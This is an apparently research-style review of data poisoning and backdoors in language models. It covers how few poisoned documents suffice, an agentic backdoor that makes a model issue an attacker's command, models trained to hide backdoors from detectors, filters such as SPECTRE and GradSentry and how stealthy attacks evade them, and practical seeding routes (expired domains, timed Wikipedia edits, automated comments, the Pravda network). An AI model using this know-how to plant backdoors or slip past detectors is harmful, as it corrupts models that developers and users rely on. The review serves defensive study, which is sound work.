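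Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out a simple case exactly. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the examples in one of two classes and gives them the wrong label. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². If the attacker poisons a tenth as many examples, the change in accuracy is about a hundredth as large, which makes it much harder to notice.

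An attacker with fewer poisoned examples needs a stronger trigger. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, but only as π^(−1/4) for a neuron that can learn the trigger as a separate feature. Reducing the poison 10,000-fold therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong for the linear classifier and 10 times as strong for the neuron. This supports the view that flexible models are easier to backdoor. However, the analysis covers a single neuron trained on unlimited data, so it cannot explain why a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a language model.

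### Where a bound on honest loss is the right kind

If an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, honest loss measures the damage directly, and a small corrupted fraction limits it. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), general quality worsened as the share of poisoned text rose.

The same kind of bound gives some protection on common subjects. Suppose a theorem guarantees that honest loss is within 0.01 of the best possible, and a subject makes up 10 percent of honest text. If the model is no better than the best one on everything else, its extra loss on that subject is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. That would rule out gibberish and probably any gross distortion, but it might allow a subtle bias. For a subject that makes up one part in 100,000 of honest text, the limit is 1,000, which is too large to rule anything out.

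This also applies to backdoors whose triggers occur naturally. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91 percent. If a tenth of honest prompts were long enough to trigger such a backdoor, a tight guarantee on honest loss could rule it out, and ordinary testing would probably find it too. An attacker can avoid both by choosing a length that honest users rarely reach.

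### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn from fewer examples, a bound that depends only on the corrupted fraction becomes less informative as models grow. An early test in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the tone of a text. A model with 3 billion parameters had more than twice the error rate of one with 770 million.

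In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Depending on the dataset, the harmful examples taught a model to answer dangerous questions, to speak badly of a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

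Larger models learned the first two behaviours significantly better. For dangerous questions, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. The evidence is weakest for backdoors, because insecure code was the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger, and it showed the same trend but not a statistically significant one (p = 0.13).

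In the Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the family's training method may be responsible, or that its smallest version may be unusually easy to poison. They tested no poisoning rate below 0.5 percent, which is about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents affected a model with 13 billion parameters.

Souly and colleagues point out that greater susceptibility in larger models would fit their result. If extra clean text slightly weakens an attack and extra parameters slightly strengthen it, the number of poisoned documents needed could stay about the same as both increase.

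*Gaperon* (2025) provides some evidence from larger models as well. It describes a family of English and French models pretrained on text that included deliberate, harmless triggers for switching language. The triggers worked more than 98 percent of the time in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters, and at least 89 percent of the time in the one with 1.5 billion. A model with 24 billion parameters can therefore learn such a backdoor during pretraining, but these rates don't show how few documents would have been enough.

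### Subtler aims need more poison

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a harder behavior. They wanted a model working as an agent on a user's computer to issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining text, so the backdoor had to survive clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

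They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poison. The table gives the results after all later training, for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request.

| Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 11% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 51% |

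The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned one, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the attack. Models of every size were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the results are good evidence that larger models learn this backdoor more easily, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

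But the attack took far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Judging by the documents' average length, 0.1 percent of the corpus was about 500,000 documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any size. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models.

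Hu and colleagues' results also leave open whether a constant number of documents would be enough for this harder aim. They tested 50,000 documents with a rare trigger, training each model on about the usual amount of text for its size. Success in 32 attempts was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. At the 0.1 percent poisoning rate, success ranged from 24 to 84 percent across three runs of the middle model with the natural trigger.

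### When clean data strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can help an attacker. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, which reduced the poisoned share from 100 percent to about 5 percent. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

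Their explanation is that when the name and the task always occur together, the model cannot separate their effects. Clean examples of the same task without the name let it do so. The same thing happened in an image classifier trained on handwritten digits with false labels and a white patch as the trigger. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the backdoor's success rate from 10 to 60 percent.

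This is consistent with a bound that grows with ε, since the bound is only an upper limit. But it means that a developer cannot test suspicious data by training on them alone, or assume that diluting them will make them safer. Clarke and colleagues found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, even with plenty of clean ones.

Other attacks weaken when diluted, as expected. Mixing in clean data could weaken the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) if the developer had enough trusted data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on models that reason step by step, success rose from zero to over 80 percent as the poisoned share rose to 2 percent. But in a dataset of fixed size, a higher share also means more poisoned examples, so this result can't show whether the share or the number matters. Clarke and colleagues' tests suggest that the kind of clean data matters.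 The backdoor was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and adding unrelated instructions weakened it but didn't remove it.

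## Can poison be told apart from rare honest data?

Robust methods protect a model by removing data that looks unusual or reducing its influence, but much of what people want a language model to know is unusual too. Text in a small language, or about an uncommon disease or an old type of boiler, may make up a tiny share of the corpus. If a filter can't distinguish such text from poison, it makes the model less useful to the people who depend on that text.

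### A minority can look exactly like an attack

Suppose only ten of the 1,000 heating websites cover steam heating, and their gradients lie 10 units from the others along one direction. Ten poisoned sites could produce the same gradients.

The honest average is 0.1 if the ten sites are genuine and 0 if they are poisoned. Bahng and Zhang's argument about robust means implies that a method that allows for 1 percent corruption and uses only the gradients must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases, however much data it has.

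If the developer wrongly removes the ten sites, the harm falls mostly on those sites and their readers. Suppose the model's loss on their text is 2.5 when it trains on that text and 5 when it doesn't. Removing the sites raises the average loss over all 1,000 honest sites by only 0.025. A guarantee on honest loss could therefore hold even if the model had learned almost nothing about steam heating, just as it could hold for a model with a backdoor. When ε is 1 percent, the spectral filter's guarantee allows it to remove about 6 percent of honest vectors, so it could remove all of a group that makes up 1 percent of them.

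Honest groups are most likely to be mistaken for attackers when their gradients point the same way, as an attacker's often do. Kim and colleagues found that examples with the same kind of answer tend to have similar gradients. A few honest contributors who share an unusual format could therefore resemble a coordinated attack.

This argument applies only to methods that use the vectors alone. A heating engineer who read the ten sites could probably tell whether they were genuine. But 1 percent of a corpus of 6 billion documents is 60 million, far too many for people to check.

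### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that rare examples can contribute a lot to a model's accuracy, and that an accurate model may have to memorise them. Removing them could therefore make the model less accurate. By Feldman's definition, a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label after training on the example, but would be unlikely to predict it without that example.

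The argument starts from the long tail of real data, in which many kinds of example are individually rare but common together. An algorithm with only one example of some kind can't determine whether it is a useless oddity or the only available example of something that will come up again. If the tail is long enough, many of these single examples matter later, and ignoring them all reduces accuracy.

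For example, suppose half of all questions about heating concern common subjects and the other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare ones. If web pages have the same mix, about 3,000 of the rare subjects will appear exactly once in a collection of 10,000 pages. Those subjects will account for about 15 percent of future questions. A model that learned nothing about subjects found on only one page would have to guess the answers to all of those questions.

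A serious objection to trimming is that it can discard rare honest data along with poison. The only page on a subject is likely to have an unusual gradient, because the model hasn't learned to predict its contents from anything else in the corpus. Certificates have a similar problem. If a model has memorised an answer from one page, removing that page changes the answer, so the answer can't be certified against even one change to the training data.

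Measuring memorisation doesn't help much either. One common measure is self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's prediction for that same example. According to *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023), a useful rare example and a mislabelled one look the same by this measure. Unlike the mislabelled example, the useful one improves the prediction for at least one test example, but a developer can check this only with good test questions on the rare subject.

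It is unclear how large the effect is for language models. Feldman's result is about classification, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions whether later theorems of this kind extend to typical datasets. It also notes that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests a further benefit, since a model may be able to combine rare things it has memorised in new ways.

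### How damage grows with the share of poison

Halder and colleagues developed their theory of this trade-off, between keeping rare data and admitting poison, to explain measurements from pretraining. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text poisoned with invented chats. In each chat, the user's message was one unusual character repeated ten times, and the reply was random text in some runs and French in others. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a model trained the same way without poison.

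If Δ is the relative increase in perplexity and ε is the poisoned fraction of tokens, they found that approximately

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where a is not a whole number. Both C and a varied with the size of the model and the length of training. The exponent matters to a developer because it determines how much a partly successful filter helps. Removing 90 percent of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of 100 if a is 2, but only by a factor of 4.6 if a is ⅔.

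They prove that a would be 2 if the model were smooth enough. Suppose there is one parameter θ, the honest loss is ½μθ², and the poison pushes θ upwards with a force g. When a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the minimum moves from 0 to about εg/μ. The honest loss is flat at its minimum, so this small move raises it by only

½μ × (εg/μ)² = ε²g²/(2μ).

The proof covers any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth (specifically, analytic) and the honest loss curves upwards in every direction. Stopping before the minimum can add a term proportional to ε, but not a fractional power of ε. A fractional exponent must therefore come from something less smooth.

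Halder and colleagues propose that the tradeoff between limiting poison and learning from rare honest data comes from cutting off a long tail. In their mathematical model, the size of an honest example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so extreme honest examples are more common when q is smaller. The learner caps every example's influence at τ. A low cap discards some of the information in rare, large examples, while a high cap gives each poisoned example more influence.

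When there is plenty of data for every parameter, the error from lost honest data is of order τ^(−(q−1)), and the error from poison is of order ετ. The table shows both for q = 4 and ε = 10⁻⁴, with all constants set to 1.

| Limit τ | Error from lost honest data | Error from poison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |

The two errors balance at τ = ε^(−1/q), which is 10 here. The extra loss is of the order of their square, which is ε^(2−2/q) in general and about 10⁻⁶ here. This agrees with the theory of robust mean estimation, where the error for data with bounded fourth moments is of order ε^(3/4). The square of that error is of order ε^(3/2), which matches the formula above for q = 4.

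The damage is much greater when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. Each example in this model carries information about only one parameter, so a typical parameter then has only a few honest examples. A poisoned example affects just one parameter, but that parameter has too little honest data to outweigh it, so its squared error is of order τ². The extra loss is therefore of order τ^(−q) + ετ². The best limit τ is about ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the extra loss of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

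| Case | Exponent of ε | Exponent at q = 4 | Best τ at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Order of extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth model, no cut | 2 | 2 | – | 0.00000001 |
| Plenty of data per parameter | 2 − 2/q | 3/2 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| Few examples per parameter | q/(q + 2) | 2/3 | 4.6 | 0.0022 |

In this example, the shortage of data makes the damage about 2,000 times as large, even though the poisoned fraction is the same. Thinner tails help only up to a point, because the exponents approach 2 and 1 as q grows. With few examples per parameter, the damage therefore never falls faster than in proportion to ε.

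Halder and colleagues prove these two rates for a simplified linear regression, and their simulations match both. The connection to language models is a hypothesis. Developers don't usually limit each example's influence this way, but Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time has a similar effect. Training makes quick progress in directions where the loss curves steeply and slow progress where it is nearly flat. If so, a model trained for longer would learn more from rare honest data, but poison would also have more time to affect it in the flat directions.

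They have some evidence for one part of this. In a model with 168 million parameters, they estimated that directions a thousand times flatter are only about ten times rarer, so the distribution has a very long tail. But they have to assume a particular distribution of honest information and poison among the flat directions, and that their training runs lasted about as long as the theory requires. The measured power law is consistent with the theory, but other mechanisms might also produce one. The power law also describes general quality, not the success rate of a backdoor.

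### Looking for poison inside the model

Most practical work on detecting backdoors uses a network's internal representations instead of its gradients. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes from an input. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, trained an image classifier on the suspect data and computed the representation of every training image. They found the direction in which the representations varied most, removed the images whose representations lay furthest out along it, and trained a new classifier on the rest. This often removed all the poisoned images. The new classifier's error rate on images with the trigger was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data.

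Representations may reveal poison that gradients hide, partly because they have far fewer dimensions. In the earlier example with ten billion parameters and a million contributors, noise alone gave the gradients a top eigenvalue of about 10,201. If the same model represented each contributor's text by 4,000 numbers, noise with variance 1 would give a top eigenvalue of only

(1 + √(4,000/1,000,000))² ≈ 1.13.

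Poison from 1 percent of contributors, 10 units away, would raise the variance in its direction to about 2 and stand out clearly. A backdoored network has also learned to recognise the trigger, so a patch of a few pixels that barely changes an image can greatly change a representation that the network uses to choose a label.

However, training also makes differences within honest data stand out, such as whether a text is in a common or a rare language. Nor does a filter on representations guarantee anything about the finished model, because limiting how far poison moves the average representation doesn't limit how far it moves the average gradient.

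The spectral-signature method fails when honest images vary more in some other direction than the data varies in the direction affected by the poison. Hayase (2026), in *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems*, describes SPECTRE, a defence first published in 2021 that deals with this problem. It uses robust statistics to estimate the covariance of the clean representations, then rescales the data so that clean examples have about the same variance in every direction. Suppose the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and poison raises the second figure to 2. Before rescaling, the first direction looks far more suspicious. After rescaling, the variances are 1 and 2, so the poison stands out. SPECTRE then scores each example along many directions, because several backdoors planted together often show up in different ones.

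Hayase compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Without a defence, an attack using 125 poisoned images succeeded 63 percent of the time. The plain spectral method removed the backdoor when at least 512 images were poisoned. With 64 to 256 poisoned images, it removed honest images instead, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. SPECTRE removed the backdoor throughout the tested range.

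Even SPECTRE depends on choosing a suitable layer, because early layers lack the features that reveal the poison and late layers mix those features with the ones for ordinary images. Known fast methods for robust covariance estimation also need on the order of d² examples for d dimensions, or about 16 million for 4,000 dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions.

### Filters for language-model data

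Text is harder to filter this way. Spectral signatures work on one label at a time, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes, so an image filter only has to compare cats with other cats. A language corpus has no such classes to separate its varied text. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which the method detected fixed triggers in simple code models at a high rate. But *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) warns that representations of code are more diverse than those of images, and that poison may not be concentrated in a single direction.

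*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent filter for fine-tuning data, goes back to gradients but uses only those of the output layer, which turns the model's last representation into predictions. It computes this gradient separately for each example, as a table of numbers, and finds the table's 16 largest singular values, which measure the gradient's strength in its main directions. It then removes examples whose gradient strength is spread unusually evenly across the 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has to teach both the ordinary task and the backdoor, which pulls the model in more directions.

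GradSentry was tested on Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on four question-and-answer datasets, with 10 percent of the examples poisoned to make the model add a malicious link. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50 and 99.5 percent of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the success rate fell to zero.

The choice of layer again mattered. On one dataset, nearly all the examples that GradSentry removed using the output layer were poisoned. With some middle layers, its automatic threshold removed almost the whole dataset, although a perfectly chosen threshold would have worked fairly well.

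Zhao and colleagues also ran the filters on data with no poison, which directly tests how each one treats unusual honest examples. The table gives the share of examples each filter kept. CUBE groups examples by their representations, and GraCeFul groups them by their gradients.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79% | 52% | 89% |
| FreebaseQA | 66% | 96% | 99.9% |
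| CoQA | 57% | 78% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 91% | 92% | 99.4% |

The older filters removed nearly half of some entirely honest datasets. GradSentry did much better, but it still removed about a tenth of WebQA, whose honest examples varied most by GradSentry's measure. The reported scores suggest that when 340 of WebQA's 3,401 examples were poisoned, GradSentry removed about 250 to 300 honest examples along with them.

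Losing honest examples barely affected average accuracy on WebQA. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but the model could have lost rare knowledge without much change in the average. A better test would measure accuracy separately on the subjects of the removed examples. Zhao and colleagues have not tried the method on pretraining data, which is far more varied than a set of similar questions.

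### Attackers who try to look normal

All these filters look for a difference that an attacker may be able to reduce. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which came within a year of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used poisoned images that closely resembled honest ones from the target class. When the researchers tested the spectral method, they even specified which class to check. The method flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests none of the 135 was poisoned.

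Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proved that some effective attacks leave almost no trace in how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. The proof uses kernel regression, which predicts from similar training examples and can stand in for a very wide neural network. When the poisoned examples are a small distance r from the input the attacker wants to affect, the attack's strength hardly depends on r, but the trace, a spike in this curvature, is proportional to r². Moving the poison ten times closer therefore makes the spike a hundred times smaller while barely changing the attack's strength.

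In Granziol's experiments with image networks, attacks also began to succeed at poison rates too low for the trace to appear. Penalising the model for being too sensitive to its input made the attacks less effective but also reduced its ability to fit its training data. By Feldman's argument, this probably affects rare examples most. The proof is about curvature with respect to the input, so it doesn't show that filters on representations must fail in the same way.

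*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks designed to balance damage against the risk of detection. The attacks got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Most of the defences assumed that the developer knew what fraction of the data was corrupted.

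GradSentry did better when its designers tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker added ordinary sentences to the questions and gave at least half of the correct answer before the malicious link. The filter still found every poisoned example. But the attacker always used the same link text, and a backdoor with a subtler effect might produce more ordinary gradients.

Trusted examples can give a filter information that the suspect data lacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) adapted SPECTRE's outlier score to use them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses them without examining representations, which an attacker can disguise. Its detector checks each answer when the model gives it. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how they affect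 the loss on that answer and on the trusted examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the answer probably depends on the same parts of the model as normal behaviour does.

In tests on language models, the detector scored a randomly chosen backdoored prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 98 percent of the time. The result held for models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine representations.

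The detector may still flag rare honest knowledge as a backdoor. Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors lie in directions where the loss on trusted data is nearly flat, because otherwise they would disturb normal behaviour. Knowledge from a few honest contributors probably lies in such directions too, unless the trusted examples cover it. In image models, the detector also flagged inputs that were merely unlike the normal data. A developer who wanted to protect the ten steam-heating sites would therefore need some trusted text about steam heating.

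## How many contributors are poisoned, and who counts as one?

Every bound so far assumes the corrupted fraction ε is known, but a developer who crawls the web doesn't know how many attackers there are. If the developer guesses too low, the guarantee doesn't apply. Guessing too high can sacrifice more honest data, because the spectral filter's guarantee allows it to remove up to about 6ε of that data, which is 30 percent if the developer sets ε at 5 percent. The developer also has to decide what counts as one contributor before estimating the fraction.

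### One operator, several fractions

Suppose the heating company collects 1,000 honest websites, each with a different owner and 200 pages of 1,000 tokens each. One attacker adds 250 pages of 400 tokens each. The table gives the attacker's share of the corpus for three ways of arranging those pages.

| Where the 250 pages are | Tokens | Documents | Websites | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One website | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
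| 50 websites, five pages each | 0.05% | 0.12% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 250 websites, one page each | 0.05% | 0.12% | 20% | 0.1% |

The poisoned share of websites varies 200-fold for the same text, depending on how the attacker distributes it across sites, and the attacker can choose the distribution after learning how the developer counts. If the defence counts documents instead, the attacker gains nothing by spreading pages over many sites but can still write more pages. The share of operators is the hardest to inflate, but a crawl shows only web addresses, so the developer can't tell who operates each site. The developer's best option is to count whichever visible unit is hardest for an attacker to multiply.

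The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is a real case of this kind. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It is one contributor if we count networks, about 150 if we count sites, and over 3.6 million if we count articles.

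The fraction also depends on which part of the corpus matters for a given answer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of an open training dataset with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found long overlaps in 1.64 percent of the documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. In some languages with little text online, state media make up a large share of crawled text, up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

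Governments write state media mainly for people to read, so it is not necessarily poison. But a government that wanted to influence models could start from these shares, which an average over the whole corpus would hide.

### What knowing the source adds

If a developer knows which contributor supplied each example, poison becomes easier to limit. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied a simple version of the problem. Many phone users each supply k samples of the word they type after some phrase, and we want to estimate the probability p of each possible next word. Honest users differ, but each one's word probabilities lie within a distance η of p, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. A fraction ε of the users may submit anything, even after seeing the honest data. The best achievable error is then of order

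η + ε/√k.

Qiao and Valiant give an algorithm that achieves this bound when ε is below 1/900. They also show that no algorithm can get the error below 2η + ε/√(2k) more than half the time, even with infinitely many users.

The √k appears because a poisoned user who supplies a larger batch can shift their word frequencies less without standing out. Suppose honest users choose a certain word half the time. If each user supplies 100 samples, an honest user will typically choose the word between 45 and 55 times, so a poisoned user who reports it 100 times stands out. To blend in, a poisoned user can shift their own frequency by only about 0.05, and if 1 percent of users do this, the average moves by 0.0005. If each user supplies a single sample, the same 1 percent can all report the word without looking unusual, and the average moves by 0.005.

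Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved a similar result for training a predictive model. For each pair of sources, their method measures how much any candidate model's average loss could differ between them. It keeps each source that is close, by this measure, to at least half of the others, and trains on the kept data. Because honest sources are the majority, any source it keeps must be close to at least one honest source, so a poisoned source that passes can do little harm. The method works without knowledge of ε, as long as fewer than half of the sources are malicious. With m examples per source, the damage in typical cases is of order ε/√m, so it shrinks towards zero as sources supply more data.

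That is impossible if the developer merges all the data without recording which source each example came from. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, for some honest data, an attacker can cause an error above ε/(8(1 − ε)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data there is. If 1 percent of sources are malicious (ε = 0.01), that threshold is about 0.13 percent. The attacker in this theorem can alter only their own sources, so the developer's disadvantage comes entirely from discarding the source labels.

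For example, suppose 1 percent of the examples on every honest site are about relief valves. The malicious 1 percent of sites supply only examples about relief valves, all with wrong answers. In the merged data, right and wrong answers about relief valves are about equally common. If the sites are kept separate, the malicious ones are obvious because they have a hundred times as much about relief valves as any other site.

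But an honest specialist would look just as odd. The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution, but the ten honest steam-heating sites don't. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for sources that contain different questions but have the same right answer to any given question. In that case, a developer can robustly learn a separate model for each source, but not one model for all of them.

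The comparison between sources also fails for very large models. A model with billions of parameters could memorise one honest site and get everything on another wrong, so the largest possible difference in loss is large for every pair, honest or not. A strong guarantee also requires a lot of data from each source. Konstantinov and colleagues show that no method can guarantee an error below ε/(8m), even with unlimited sources. This favours a few large contributors over millions of people who each write a few comments.

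### When more data per source stops helping

In Qiao and Valiant's formula, more data per source reduces only the second term. The table shows the sum of the two terms, ignoring constants, when one contributor in a thousand is poisoned.

| Samples per contributor (k) | ε/√k | Total if η = 0.0001 | Total if η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0201 |
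| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.02001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.020001 |

When honest contributors are nearly identical, a million samples from each reduce the total elevenfold. With η = 0.02, meaning they choose about one word in a hundred differently, the same number of samples reduces it by less than 5 percent. If η is larger than ε, knowing the source can at best halve this bound. People's writing surely differs by more than one word in a thousand, so for a web corpus η probably dominates from the start.

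Not all of η is damage from the attack, however. Qiao and Valiant allow every honest contributor to differ from p in the same direction, and no method could correct for that even if nobody cheated. A developer who only wants the average of the honest contributors has an easier problem. For a single word, a poisoned contributor can then hide within a range of about η + 1/√k, so together the poisoned contributors can move the average by about

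ε × (η + 1/√k),

ignoring logarithms. With η = 0.02 and ε = 0.1 percent, this levels off at about 0.00002, and more data per contributor stops helping much once k exceeds about 2,500. The remaining error is small for a common word. For a rare one, such as the name of an uncommon part, it could exceed the word's true probability.

Later algorithms are faster than Qiao and Valiant's, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of possible words. But the error bound in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) still includes a term for differences among honest contributors. The number of contributors needed is another obstacle. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) cites a fast estimator that needs on the order of n/ε² contributors, where n is the number of possible words and ε is the fraction of contributors who are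 poisoned. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1 percent, that is roughly 100 billion contributors to learn which word follows a single phrase.

### Text that arrives under someone else's name

All these results assume that the developer knows who supplied what. On the web, an attacker can often publish under an honest contributor's name.

Comment sections are the simplest way for one person to plant text on many sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* considers an attacker who uses software to post the comments automatically. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much training text, 3.4 percent had comment sections. In simulations, 72 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters used for Olmo 3's corpus. Multiplying the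 three rates gives 0.13 percent, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. The attacker may need more attempts than this, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a simulation can't detect.

A developer who counts websites would find no malicious ones here, because every comment is on an honest site. One model with 1.3 billion parameters was pretrained on data in which comments favouring one company over its rival made up 0.001 percent of the tokens. Its answers favoured that company on 63.7 percent of test questions, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean data, the difference was only 2.3 percentage points.

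An attacker can also buy a domain that used to host harmless content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines image datasets that developers distribute as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. That buys only a few of the dataset's 5.6 million domains, so counting domains instead of images would have made the attack look about a hundred times smaller. A list of trusted domains wouldn't help, because the domains were on the list before the attacker bought them. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this attack. They recommended publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which reveals any later change, and the maintainers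 of six of the ten datasets they examined did so.

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but model developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Carlini and colleagues showed that the snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach an article and edit that article just before. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later. Wikipedia could prevent this by keeping each edit out of the snapshot until trusted editors have had time to check it.

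DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that Wikipedia articles in several languages also linked to the Pravda network's sites. Articles in Bashkir had 28 such links and articles in Tatar had 25. Both languages have little text online.

Honest people also copy planted text without knowing where it came from. Waight and colleagues found that only 12 percent of the documents that matched state-scripted articles were on known government or news domains. Some of the others may have been on official sites the researchers didn't recognise, but many were probably copies. In the theorems, each contributor is either honest or poisoned, and someone who repeats a planted claim in good faith is honest by definition. A certificate against changes to 25 websites therefore doesn't cover an attacker who controls one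 site if 30 others have copied from it.

### Attempts to seed training data in 2025 and 2026

Since Carlini and colleagues wrote, researchers have documented several deliberate attempts to get text into training data. DFRLab (2026), in *Pravda in the pipeline*, searched Common Crawl for articles from the English-language Pravda site and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl has roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002 percent of it. That is still far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but Pravda aims to change beliefs, which may take more documents.

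It is unclear how much this has affected models. The misinformation tracker NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of its tests. But the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a later test of four chatbots in which 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Neither result isolates the effect of training data, since many chatbots also search the web before answering.

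To look for training effects, DFRLab gave the opening of an article to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that does no searching, and checked whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The model's training data end in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the test provides little evidence about Pravda itself.

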